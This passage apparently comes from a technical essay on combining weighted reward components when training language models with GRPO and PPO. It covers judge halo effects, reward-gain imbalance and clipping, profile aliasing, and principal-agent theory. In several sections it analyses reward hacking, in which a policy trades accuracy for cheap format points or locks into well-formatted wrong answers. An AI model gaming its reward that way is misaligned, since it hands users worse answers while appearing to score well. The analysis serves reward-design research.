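Nvidia's finding that whole-number weights do almost as well as finely tuned ones has a well-known precedent. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared weights fitted by regression with "improper" weights, which can be equal, guessed or even drawn at random with the right signs. On new cases, equal weights predicted graduate students' grades slightly better than regression weights did (a correlation of 0.60 against 0.57). They did worse at telling neurotic from psychotic patients (0.34 against 0.46), but still better than the average clinician. Dawes advised choosing the right variables, getting their signs right, putting them on a common scale and adding them up.

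This is partly because regression weights fitted to a small sample also fit its noise, and partly because sums with different weights tend to agree when their components rise and fall together. For example, if the four research-summary components have the same spread, the total with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has a correlation of 0.98 with an equally weighted total when every pair of components has a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between the totals is 0.91 when the components are uncorrelated, and 0.53 when every pair has a correlation of −0.3, so that gains on one component tend to come with losses on others.

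Dawes's result may not carry over to training, because a policy changes what it writes in response to the weights, whereas the students' records were already complete when he added them up. Suppose the policy can raise its coverage score by 0.12 for every 0.10 it loses on accuracy. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.3 on coverage, this trade takes 0.040 off the total score and adds 0.036, so training discourages it. With equal weights of 0.25, it takes off 0.025 and adds 0.030, so training favours it for as long as the trade is available. Two sets of weights that rank today's summaries almost identically can therefore lead to very different policies.

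The experiments don't show how often this happens. Gunjal and colleagues' test without labels did involve training, and it fits Dawes's result. But wrong weights alone sometimes did harm in Pan and colleagues' simulators, and Wu and colleagues changed a policy's answers markedly by halving one weight. Nvidia's training runs are harder to interpret. Correctness had the largest weight in the training reward, yet training with PPO lowered the policy's score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, from 0.603 to 0.563. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy drifted because its training prompts included few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test, which would mean that the weights didn't cause the drop.

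### Justifying 0.4 over 0.3

Weights fitted to data still depend on the judgement of whoever built the data. RewardBench's makers chose to weight its four categories equally in the overall score, and Nvidia's weights would have come out differently if safety had counted double. Some of the preferences also come from GPT-4 rather than people. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that three of the six subsets in the category that tests great responses against good ones use GPT-4's verdicts as the right answers. GPT-4 also rated UltraFeedback, which, with 340,000 pairs, is the largest set behind ArmoRM's gating network.

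A designer who sets weights by hand at least knows whose judgement they reflect. For the research summary, the designer can easily defend giving accuracy a positive weight, and a larger one than coverage, because a reader can look up a missing point but may never notice a false one. The exact ratio is harder to defend. Weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 0.3 for coverage treat a gain of 0.3 in accuracy as equal to a gain of 0.4 in coverage. The designer can test this by showing readers pairs of summaries that differ by those amounts, one better on accuracy and the other on coverage. If readers consistently prefer the more accurate summary, the weight on accuracy is too low relative to coverage.

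But the formula treats a fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.6 as being as bad as a fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and readers who accept the trade for a mostly accurate summary may refuse it for one that is already unreliable. Readers' answers about existing summaries also can't show what a policy will write after training on the weights. To find that out, the designer would have to train one policy with 0.4 on accuracy and 0.3 on coverage, train another with the two weights swapped, and ask readers which policy's summaries they prefer.

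## Do the component labels and weights mean what they say?

Readers' comparisons of summaries can justify a weight of 0.4 on accuracy only if the accuracy score measures accuracy and the weight gives that score the intended influence. Either condition can fail, because scores with different labels often measure much the same thing, and a component's influence depends on how its scores vary as well as on its weight.

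### Testing ArmoRM's labels

ArmoRM gives every response 19 named scores. An informal audit calculated the rank correlation between each pair of scores on 1,600 responses. Of the 171 pairs, 25 had a correlation above 0.7, and the scores formed roughly five clusters. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, almost the same as in HelpSteer2's human ratings (0.94).

The audit also tested linear separability by training linear classifiers to predict from ArmoRM's internal state whether a response scored above or below the median on each output. They were right 74% to 92% of the time. This is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. ArmoRM computes every output as a linear function of that same state, so a linear classifier should do well whatever the output measures.

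A better test is whether an output predicts people's choices. The results of this test depended heavily on the dataset. Only one of the 19 outputs passed on 800 pairs from a general preference dataset, while 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on pairs from HelpSteer2. In the general dataset, people had chosen the more helpful response in some pairs and the less harmful one in others. The audit used the first 800 pairs, not a random sample. If most of them were about harm, a sound helpfulness score would often have favoured the rejected response.

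A more basic problem is that some of the audit's labels must be wrong. It reports results for outputs called engagement, relevance, depth and harmlessness, none of which is among the 19 that Wang, Xiong and colleagues listed. Its results for individual outputs are therefore unreliable, but its count of highly correlated pairs still stands because it doesn't depend on the labels.

*reward-lens* compared ArmoRM's internal directions for four qualities and found that all of them pointed partly the same way, with cosines from 0.341 to 0.954 (1 would mean identical directions). It also listed the ten parts of the network that contributed most to the reward for each quality. For any two qualities, 43% to 67% of the parts on either list were on both. In a reward model with a single output, the overlap was 82% to 100%. ArmoRM's computation therefore seems to differ between qualities, but less cleanly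 than 19 separate names suggest.

The library's other tests suggest caution in reading such breakdowns, because a part of the network that appears to supply much of the score may make little difference when it is changed. One method splits the reward into the contributions of 64 parts of the network. Another swaps a part's activity between a better and a worse response and measures how much the reward changes. For ArmoRM, the two measures were essentially unrelated, with a mean rank correlation of −0.027, though the test used only one pair of responses for each of three qualities.

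### Attribute scores on unfamiliar prompts

An accurate attribute score may become less reliable on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, tested this with 2-billion-parameter models. They trained one reward model on overall preferences and another on HelpSteer2's attribute ratings, then used the two together on prompts from a different dataset. They used a larger reward model trained on that other dataset as the measure of true quality.

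When Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, adding the attribute scores helped, and true quality rose steadily with the reward. True quality fell with an earlier method that separated only length from quality. But in a second test, where the reward model picked the best of up to 405 responses, the combined score did worse than the preference model alone. They blame the attribute model, which was weak because detailed ratings are scarce.

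To fix this, they trained one model to produce both the overall preference score and the attribute scores, and it did better than the separate models in both tests. After joint training, the overall score alone worked about as well as its average with the attribute scores. Learning to predict the attributes seems to have improved the model's internal representation, and a designer could get that benefit without choosing any weights.

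### The halo effect

A good response is often good in several ways, so correlated scores do not prove that the labels are wrong. But raters can also create correlation through the halo effect, in which their general impression of a response influences how they rate its separate qualities. A reader who likes a research summary's style may rate its accuracy too highly without checking the facts.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike documented the halo effect in human ratings in 1920. Raters let their general impression of a person influence their scores for separate traits. Language models can do something similar, which is one reason the judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mark criteria one at a time in the main runs.

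*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. The Portuguese essays had five sub-scores each. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality and each judge's severity, and counted any remaining correlation between a judge's sub-scores as halo. The planned comparison, which used human ratings from a different exam, suggested that the models had at least as much halo as trained people. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same exams, no model showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

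Scoring each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo effect. But this takes five calls per essay instead of one, and GRPO needs those five calls for every response in a group. Sunkavalli's judges differed in average severity by up to 219 points out of 1,000, but a constant offset doesn't affect GRPO's advantages.

### Correlated components act together

If two components always have the same score, a weighted sum contains w₁r + w₂r = (w₁ + w₂)r. They act as one component with their weights added. When the correlation is high but imperfect, this is approximately true. For components with equal spread, the covariance of component k with the total is proportional to

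wₖ + (the sum of wⱼ × ρⱼₖ over the other components)

where ρⱼₖ is the correlation between components j and k. Suppose clarity and format have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the rest. Clarity's weight of 0.2 then acts like 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29, and format's weight of 0.1 acts like 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. The designer meant clarity to count twice as much as format, but the two are almost equally good predictors of the total.

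In the group of four research summaries, accuracy has the largest weight, 0.4, but its correlation with the total is −0.05. The other three components have correlations with the total of between 0.59 and 0.75. This happens because coverage and clarity have a correlation of 0.998 with each other, so they act almost as one component with a weight of 0.5, and both tend to be low when accuracy is high.

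Redundant criteria in a rubric can create the same effect. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out criteria at random during training so that the policy cannot rely on any one of them. If three criteria express the same requirement and each is independently left out half the time, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. The method therefore groups similar criteria and drops them together.

While training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy to use software tools, Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) found that correlations between the rewards accounted for 34% of the variance of their sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four (*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*). Some of the correlation was built in, because the rewards for format, length and structure were zero whenever the accuracy reward was not positive.

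One attempt to correct for correlations between rewards used whitening, which converts the rewards into uncorrelated components that each stay close to one original reward, and then applied the weights to those components. In the runs with three or four rewards, the total training reward was nearly 4% higher than with a method that normalises each reward separately, but accuracy on new tasks did not improve.

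Whitening can also reverse a reward. If two rewards have weights a and b, the smaller weight becomes negative when the rewards' correlation is above 2ab / (a² + b²). For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. In a maths experiment the correlation was about 0.98, which turned those weights into 2.94 and −2.01. Training then lowered the format reward from 0.67 to 0.13.

Whether to correct for correlation between scores depends on what the weights are for. If a designer values accuracy and clarity separately, a summary that has both should get credit for both. Olaleye and colleagues point out that weights meant for the raw rewards need no correction. The case for correction is stronger when two scores measure the same quality, or when a halo effect has made them similar because the judge's impression of one quality influenced the score for the other.

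Correlation also makes it harder to remove an unwanted influence. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue that reducing a reward model's reliance on one feature, such as length, can shift training pressure onto correlated features.

### Influence depends on spread

A component can also have an accurate label, no correlation with the others and still have much less influence than its weight suggests. For uncorrelated components, each one's share of the variance of the total is

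wₖ²σₖ² / (the sum of w²σ² over all components)

where σ is a component's standard deviation. Take two components with equal weights and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.05. The first supplies 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.0025), or about 97% of the variance. To have equal influence, the second would need six times the weight.

In GRPO, the relevant spread is that of the scores within one group of responses. It can differ a lot between components because they are scored differently. A pass-or-fail check has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the group passes, while judges' ratings tend to bunch together. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges often scored better responses above 8 out of 10 and worse ones only slightly lower.

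Suppose a designer gives a judge's accuracy rating a weight of 0.8 and a pass-or-fail format check a weight of 0.2. If the accuracy ratings have a standard deviation of 0.05 and half the responses pass the format check, the format check accounts for 86% of the variance in the total score. The training update would mostly reward formatting, even though accuracy has four times the weight.

Some training methods divide each component by its spread within the group. *MatrixReward* (2026) does almost the opposite. It compares the responses in a group on each criterion and gives more weight to criteria on which the results vary more, because these help tell the responses apart. It gives less weight to criteria highly correlated with others, then combines these weights with weights for importance.

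Both approaches can make sense, because the spread in scores may come from real differences between responses or from noise in the judging. If every summary is equally accurate, the variation in their accuracy ratings is all noise, and dividing by the spread magnifies it. Telling the two cases apart requires labels showing which responses meet each criterion, because the variance can be the same in both.

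### Reward gain

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, used such labels. They define a criterion's reward gain, Δ, as the judge's average score for responses that meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. Any score can then be written as

score = a + Δ × Y + ε

Here a is the average score for responses that do not meet the criterion, Y is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not, and ε is the residual, or how far this score is from the judge's typical score for responses with the same Y.

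Suppose a judge gives an average score of a to responses that fail a criterion and a + Δ to responses that meet it. If a share θ of responses meets the criterion, the average score is a + Δθ, and the criterion contributes wa + wΔθ to the average total, where w is its weight. Only the second term changes as more responses meet the criterion, so the effective weight is wΔ. If two criteria have equal weights but Δ is 0.8 for one and 0.35 for the other, the first counts for more than twice as much as the second.

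The gains varied widely in practice. Fan and colleagues took the log-probability that a judge would answer "Yes" to a criterion and subtracted the log-probability that it would answer "No". With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral-7B as judge, the gains on the labelled dataset PointRubric averaged about 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

Even the right weights can be unhelpful. PointRubric gives hard criteria a weight of 3 and soft ones a weight of 1. Fan and colleagues ranked the responses in each group by their official totals and tested whether a judge's scores could reproduce the ranking. They compared the official weights with equal ones in ten settings, using two judges and five ways of converting the scores. The official weights raised the share of groups ranked entirely correctly in four settings, lowered it in four and made no difference in two. All the changes were below two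 percentage points, even though the official weights had an advantage, because they also defined the correct ranking.

### Where a wrong ranking comes from

Fan and colleagues then split the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts. Suppose there are K equally weighted criteria and response P meets more of them than response Q. The difference is exactly B + G + E:

- **B, the base signal:** the average gain times the number of extra criteria that P meets, divided by K. This would be the whole difference if all gains were equal and the judge had no residuals.
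- **G, the imbalance:** the effect of unequal gains. For each criterion that only P meets, add its gain minus the average gain. For each that only Q meets, subtract it. Then divide by K.
- **E, the residuals:** P's residuals minus Q's, added over all the criteria and divided by K.

Consider two research summaries and three criteria. For simplicity, the judge gives 0 for every unmet criterion and has no residuals.

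| Criterion | Gain | P | Q | P, clipped | Q, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the sample size | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Explains the main limitation | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Does not overstate the result | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.50** | **0.23** | **0.27** | **0.23** | **0.12** |

P meets two criteria and Q meets one, but Q gets the higher reward. The base signal favours P by 0.50 × 1 / 3 = 0.17, but the imbalance is (−0.15 − 0.15 − 0.30) / 3 = −0.20, which is enough to reverse the order. This happens because the judge is much more confident about sample sizes, even though it makes no mistake on any criterion.

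The imbalance can also help. If instead P had stated the sample size and Q had explained the main limitation, G would have been (0.30 − 0.15 + 0.15) / 3 = +0.10, widening P's lead. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B's scores ordered 99.00% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44% when G was negative.

### Why equal gains made rankings worse

Fan and colleagues found that equalizing the gains made the rankings worse rather than better. They used the true labels to subtract a from each score and divide by Δ, so that unmet criteria averaged 0 and met ones averaged 1. Designers normally can't do this during training, because it requires knowing which responses meet each criterion. The table shows the percentage of groups ranked entirely correctly, including the results of the clipping method that they proposed instead.

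| Judge | Dataset | Original scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 75.30 | 70.26 | 77.22 |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 14.87 | 12.39 | 16.11 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 84.89 | 79.14 | 85.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 36.99 | 21.95 | 42.12 |

(The figures are much lower for RubricHub-6 because each group has six responses and 16 criteria, and one reversed pair counts as a failure. Its labels also come from models.)

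Fan and colleagues explain that dividing a score by its gain also divides the residual. Suppose residuals are typically 0.15 for both the sample size and the main limitation. After division by 0.80 and 0.35, they become 0.19 and 0.43. The main limitation, which was the hardest criterion for the judge to assess, now contributes the most noise. Equalising the gains removes G but can make E larger relative to the base signal.

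The procedure may also have added noise in another way. When every response in a group met a criterion, or none did, the criterion had no gain to equalise and kept its original scores. Such criteria don't help distinguish better responses from worse ones, but their residuals stayed at full size while the informative scores shrank. With average gains of about 22 for Mistral-7B on PointRubric, this effect could be large. It would also be consistent with the smaller losses that Fan and colleagues found when they first converted the scores to probabilities, which already have gains below 1. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this correction, but weaker evidence against equal gains in themselves.

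### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues' alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme differences but keeps moderate ones, and it needs no labels. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all responses on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster so that scores are as close as possible to the median of their own cluster. The two medians become a floor and a ceiling. Scores outside that range move to the nearer limit, and the reward is the weighted average of the resulting scores.

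In the example, the low cluster contains the three zeros and the high one contains 0.35, 0.35 and 0.80. The medians are 0 and 0.35, so Q's score for stating the sample size falls from 0.80 to 0.35, and P now has the higher total. Of the 74 real pairs that clipping corrected across both judges and both datasets, 58 were of this kind, with a negative G.

The gains in ranking accuracy were mostly small and seem to have come largely from the ceiling. The method ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly with only a ceiling and 1,007 with both limits. On a separate test portion of PointRubric, clipping with equal weights did slightly worse than the original scores when Qwen3.6-27B was the judge (81.00% against 81.57%).

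The difference was larger after training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts that had 31 or 32 criteria each, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, where another model grades the responses on a scale from 10 to 100, the model scored 43.32 before training. Training on the original scores raised this to 45.83, on probabilities to 48.53, and on clipped scores to 52.24, each averaged over three runs. However, clipping treats justified and mistaken high scores the same way, so if the judge wrongly gives Q a high score for its sample size, Q still gets credit up to the ceiling.

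## What does a weighted average hide, and why does training exploit it?

Very different research summaries can have the same total score. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for accuracy, 0.3 for coverage, 0.2 for clarity and 0.1 for format. A summary that scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.5 for coverage, 0.6 for clarity and 0.5 for format gets a total of 0.68. A summary that scores only 0.3 for accuracy gets the same total if it scores 1.0 for coverage, 0.9 for clarity and 0.8 for format. In the same GRPO group, the two would have the same advantage, even if the judge had scored every component correctly.

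### Different profiles, one total

Yuan and colleagues use the term profile aliasing for cases where different component scores give the same total. With three equally weighted components for accuracy, format and length, the profiles [1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 0] and [0, 0, 1] all have the same total. In a maths problem, these could be a correct answer in the wrong format, a wrong answer in the right format, and a response that scores only on length.

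*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple paper on training image-captioning models, proves the general version for GRPO. If the other responses in a group stay fixed, a response's advantage depends on its reward profile only through the total. Ye and colleagues prefer to normalise each component separately before adding. Within any one group, though, the result is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by the component's spread, so different profiles can tie.

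Any rule that combines four scores into one number has to rate some different sets of scores equally, which does no harm if the designer is indifferent between them. Unlike other rules, a weighted average always lets the same gain on one component make up for the same loss on another, even when a summary is already useless.

This lets high scores on some components compensate for a low score on another. If accuracy falls from 0.9 to zero, the total falls by 0.36, but full marks on the other three components are worth 0.60. A summary that scores zero on accuracy can therefore total 0.60, more than summaries C and D, which scored 0.6 and 0.7 on accuracy but totaled 0.50 and 0.57.

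Giving accuracy a bigger weight is only a partial fix. If every component is pass-or-fail, a weight above half the total makes accuracy decisive, because the other components together can't outweigh it. With graded scores, a weight above half isn't enough. At a weight of 0.6, a fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the total by 0.24, but the other components can raise it by up to 0.40. And in a rubric of thirty criteria, if one has more than half the weight, the other 29 do little more than break ties.

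### Balanced options that no weights select

Some good compromises never get the highest total score, whatever the weights. For example, a word limit might be so tight that only three kinds of summary are possible. One states a single result with all its qualifications and scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for coverage. Another lists every result carelessly and scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for coverage. The third is a compromise that scores 0.45 on both. With a weight of w on accuracy and 1 − w on coverage, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so one of the first two summaries always scores higher than the compromise.

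Yet the balanced summary is Pareto optimal, meaning no available option is at least as good on every component and better on one. If the three summaries formed a GRPO group with equal weights on the two components, the two lopsided ones would each get an advantage of +0.71 and the balanced one would get −1.41, so training would push the policy away from the balanced summary.

Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explained geometrically why weighted sums can miss parts of the Pareto set. On a graph of accuracy against coverage, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. Finding the highest total means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available option. That option is never in a dent in the curve, whatever the slope, so no choice of weights selects (0.45,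 0.45), which lies in a dent just inside the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

They also looked at why evenly spaced weights give unevenly spaced results even when there are no dents. If the balanced summary scored 0.55 on both components, it would win only for w between 0.45 and 0.55. A designer who tried 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1 would get it once and each of the lopsided summaries five times. Someone who tried only a few weights might see the policy jump from one extreme to the other and wrongly conclude that nothing in between was possible.

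A weighted sum is exactly right for some problems. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a mine whose owner sells several minerals at market prices. The weights are the prices, and the total is the owner's income. But an owner who wants to satisfy clients with different needs might prefer a site with some of each mineral, even if it holds less overall, and there may be no set of weights that gives that site the highest total.

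### Does mixing policies solve the problem?

A policy draws its responses at random, so it could write the accurate summary half the time and the broad one the other half. Its average profile would be (0.5, 0.5), which is higher than (0.45, 0.45) on both components.

Mathematical results support this reply. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that when policies can randomise, the average profiles they can reach form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that mixing deterministic policies, no more of them than there are objectives, is enough to reach an optimum, even when a nonlinear rule combines the averages.

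But the average matters only to someone who receives it. The mine owner, who sells a whole year's output, does. A reader of a single summary gets either the one that covers almost nothing or the one full of errors. If a summary is only as useful as its weaker component, the balanced one is worth 0.45 to its reader and each of the others is worth 0. Applying the same rule to the policy's average component scores gives 0.5, but no reader gets a summary worth that much.

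*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) calls the two calculations scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. The first averages each component across outcomes and then combines the averages, while the second combines the components of each outcome and then averages the results. Its example of the second is a commuter who needs to reach work on time every day, so a good average journey doesn't make up for a late one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) makes the same point about patients, who each care about their own balance of cure and side effects. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) points out that the two calculations agree if the rule for combining components is linear, but can favour different policies if it isn't. A weighted average is linear,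 so it can't distinguish a policy that always writes balanced summaries from one that alternates between extremes with the same average.

Training on the weighted total wouldn't keep the policy at the half-and-half mix anyway. With equal weights, the expected total is 0.5 for any mix of the two lopsided summaries, even if the policy produces only one of them. With unequal weights, producing only one of them gives the highest expected total.

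### Why cheap components pay more

Compensation explains which responses can get high totals. Which of them training finds depends on what is easy to learn. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* sets out the argument for rubrics. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and the weights are positive and add up to 1, its expected reward is

E[R] = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Raising pᵢ by 0.1 always adds 0.1 × wᵢ to the total score, however hard that was and however badly the policy does on everything else. The paper's example is a medical consultation in which the right decision about urgency adds as much to the score as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy can't reliably do, whereas after pretraining it needs almost no further training to give the reminder.

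Graded components work the same way, with average scores in place of probabilities. Suppose raising the accuracy score takes ten times as much effort as raising the format score by the same amount.

| Component | Weight | Gain in total from a rise of 0.1 | Effort needed | Gain per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4 | 0.040 | 5 | 0.008 |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.020 |

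A unit of effort spent on format raises the total score two and a half times as much as one spent on accuracy, even though accuracy has four times the weight. To make the two gains equal, the designer would have to give accuracy ten times the weight of format.

For a policy, "effort" may mean how rare success is, because reinforcement can only strengthen what the policy already writes sometimes. If both components are pass-or-fail, we can model each success rate p as a logistic (S-shaped) function of its own internal number. A small increase in that number raises the expected reward in proportion to w × p × (1 − p), where w is the component's weight. If 2% of responses pass on accuracy and 50% pass on format, this is 0.4 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.008 for accuracy and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 for format. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the ratio, because it applies to the total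 of both components.

Making the easy gains in format first is fine if the designer really values format at a quarter of accuracy in every summary. But tidy headings are worth very little on a summary that is wrong, and a fixed weight rewards them just as much there. The argument also shows only what the reward favours. As *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* says, it does not prove that training will produce that result.

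### What happens when the cheap component is full?

A format score can't go above 1.0, so once a model has earned those easy points, it can raise its total only through accuracy. If the components were independent and accurate responses stayed common enough to learn from, training would improve format first and accuracy later, and the format score would affect only the order of learning.

But components usually depend on the same limited resource, such as length. In a 300-word summary, every heading takes up space that a qualification could have used. Suppose format has a weight of 0.1 and accuracy a weight of 0.4, and gaining the last 0.1 of format lowers accuracy by 0.02. The total rises by 0.010 from format and falls by 0.008 from accuracy, so training favors the change. Once format reaches its maximum, training still doesn't restore the lost accuracy, because reversing the change would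 lower the total by 0.002.

Policies also rarely earn all the points on a long rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on summed medical criteria raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to only 32.1 out of 100, so it still missed about two-thirds of the points. Some of the unmet criteria are surely hard, but with dozens of criteria per prompt, there is likely to be another easy one the policy can learn to meet.

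If 2% of responses are accurate, about 85% of GRPO's groups of eight contain no accurate response, and in those groups accuracy has no effect on the advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that this can trap a policy in what they call shortcut lock-in, where well-formatted wrong answers dominate the groups and leave the policy few better examples to learn from.

A policy can still escape this trap if it occasionally writes a good response. If seven responses are equally wrong and an eighth differs from them only in being right, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, which is a very strong push toward it. The policy can't recover if it has stopped producing good responses, or if the rare accurate ones lose as much on format as they gain on accuracy.

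### Workers with several tasks

Economists studied this problem long before anyone trained language models. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while critics thought they would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing skills to drill whatever was on the test. Paying factory workers per item creates a similar problem, because they may make more items of lower quality or neglect the machines.

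In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost. The employer sees noisy measures of performance and pays a fixed amount plus a weighted sum of the measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom focus on the case where the cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. An extra hour then costs the worker the same on any task, so the worker will divide attention among several tasks only if an extra hour earns the same on each. If the employer can't measure one task, the worker earns nothing for an extra hour on it. An extra hour on the measured task must then earn nothing too, or the worker will give that task all their attention.

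They apply this to home repairs. A homeowner can check whether a contractor finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. The best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk. This result depends on people being willing to do some work for a fixed wage. In the model, the contractor likes working up to a point and doesn't care how the hours are split between tasks, so the homeowner can just ask for attention to detail.

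The conclusion changes when one task makes the other easier. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains the standard terms: tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost. Let task 1 be teaching basic skills, which a test measures without error, and task 2 be teaching higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. If the teacher does some of both, the best rate of pay for test results is

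B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₂₂ is how quickly the marginal cost of task 2 rises as the teacher does more of task 2, and C₁₂ is how quickly that same marginal cost rises as the teacher does more of task 1. In this example, both values are 1. If the ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂ is 0.5, the tasks are substitutes and the best rate is 0.5, half what the measured work is worth. If the ratio is 1.2, the best rate is −0.2, so the school should penalise good test results. If the ratio is −0.5, the tasks are complements and the best rate is 1.5, so the school should pay more than the measured work is worth.

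So for the research summary, rewarding coverage needn't hurt accuracy, because reading the source paper more closely may improve both. Rewarding headings is more likely to reduce accuracy, at least when the summary has to be short.

Not all of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies work for models. A fixed wage corresponds to a constant reward, and in GRPO the policy learns nothing from a constant reward, though it keeps whatever accuracy it had. Shrinking the reward to weaken all the incentives doesn't work either, because GRPO rescales it. The designer could instead train for fewer steps or increase the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Their advice to put easily measured work and hard-to-measure work in separate jobs is easier to follow. For example, a program could add the headings after the policy has written the text, and the designer could drop format from the reward.

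*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model directly to AI training. The AI system divides a fixed amount of effort among many aspects of quality, the evaluation covers only some of them, and each extra unit of effort on an aspect achieves less than the one before. With these diminishing returns, effort in the earlier example would go into format only until its return fell from 0.020 to 0.008, the return on accuracy.

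Wang and Huang prove that aspects outside the evaluation get less effort than would be best for the designer, and conclude that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. The proof compares the system with the best possible division of effort, and a policy can fall short of that and still be much better than it was before training. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that the shortfall shrinks if the unmeasured aspects improve along with the measured ones, and that their result doesn't apply if the evaluation covers everything.

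### Attributes left out of the reward

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete reward leaves people worse off than they were at the start. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world, but the reward includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point increasing one attribute means reducing another.

If optimisation converges in such a world, every attribute that the reward doesn't mention ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher reward.

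Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of these four scores can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement. The table shows one way the scores could change from an invented starting point where diversity and well-being are high.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
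|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but true utility rises only until all four attributes are equal, then falls below its starting value. Someone who stopped checking midway would have thought the reward was working well.

The loss in this case is modest, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which it has no limit. The world must become either impossible or undesirable when pushed far enough in any direction, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neither unlimited loss nor the full course of optimization is likely to apply to a language model trained for 300 steps on scores that can't go below zero. The assumption that resources are fixed may also fail, because a model can get better at several things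 at once.

The theorem about minimum levels is still useful to a designer because it holds for any continuous reward that increases with every attribute it includes, not just a weighted sum. Changing how the scores are combined therefore won't make up for a missing component. The theorem doesn't cover a component with a small weight, which still has some protection.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the system from changing the attributes the reward leaves out, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model is a crude version of this. The second remedy is to keep revising the reward. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the true value of a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. This is like the gain per unit of effort in the earlier table, but with true value in place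 of the weight. If the reward covers the most sensitive attributes and the system doesn't waste resources, small improvements in the reward also raise true utility. When the sensitivities change, the designer has to choose the attributes again.

### Long chains in molecule design

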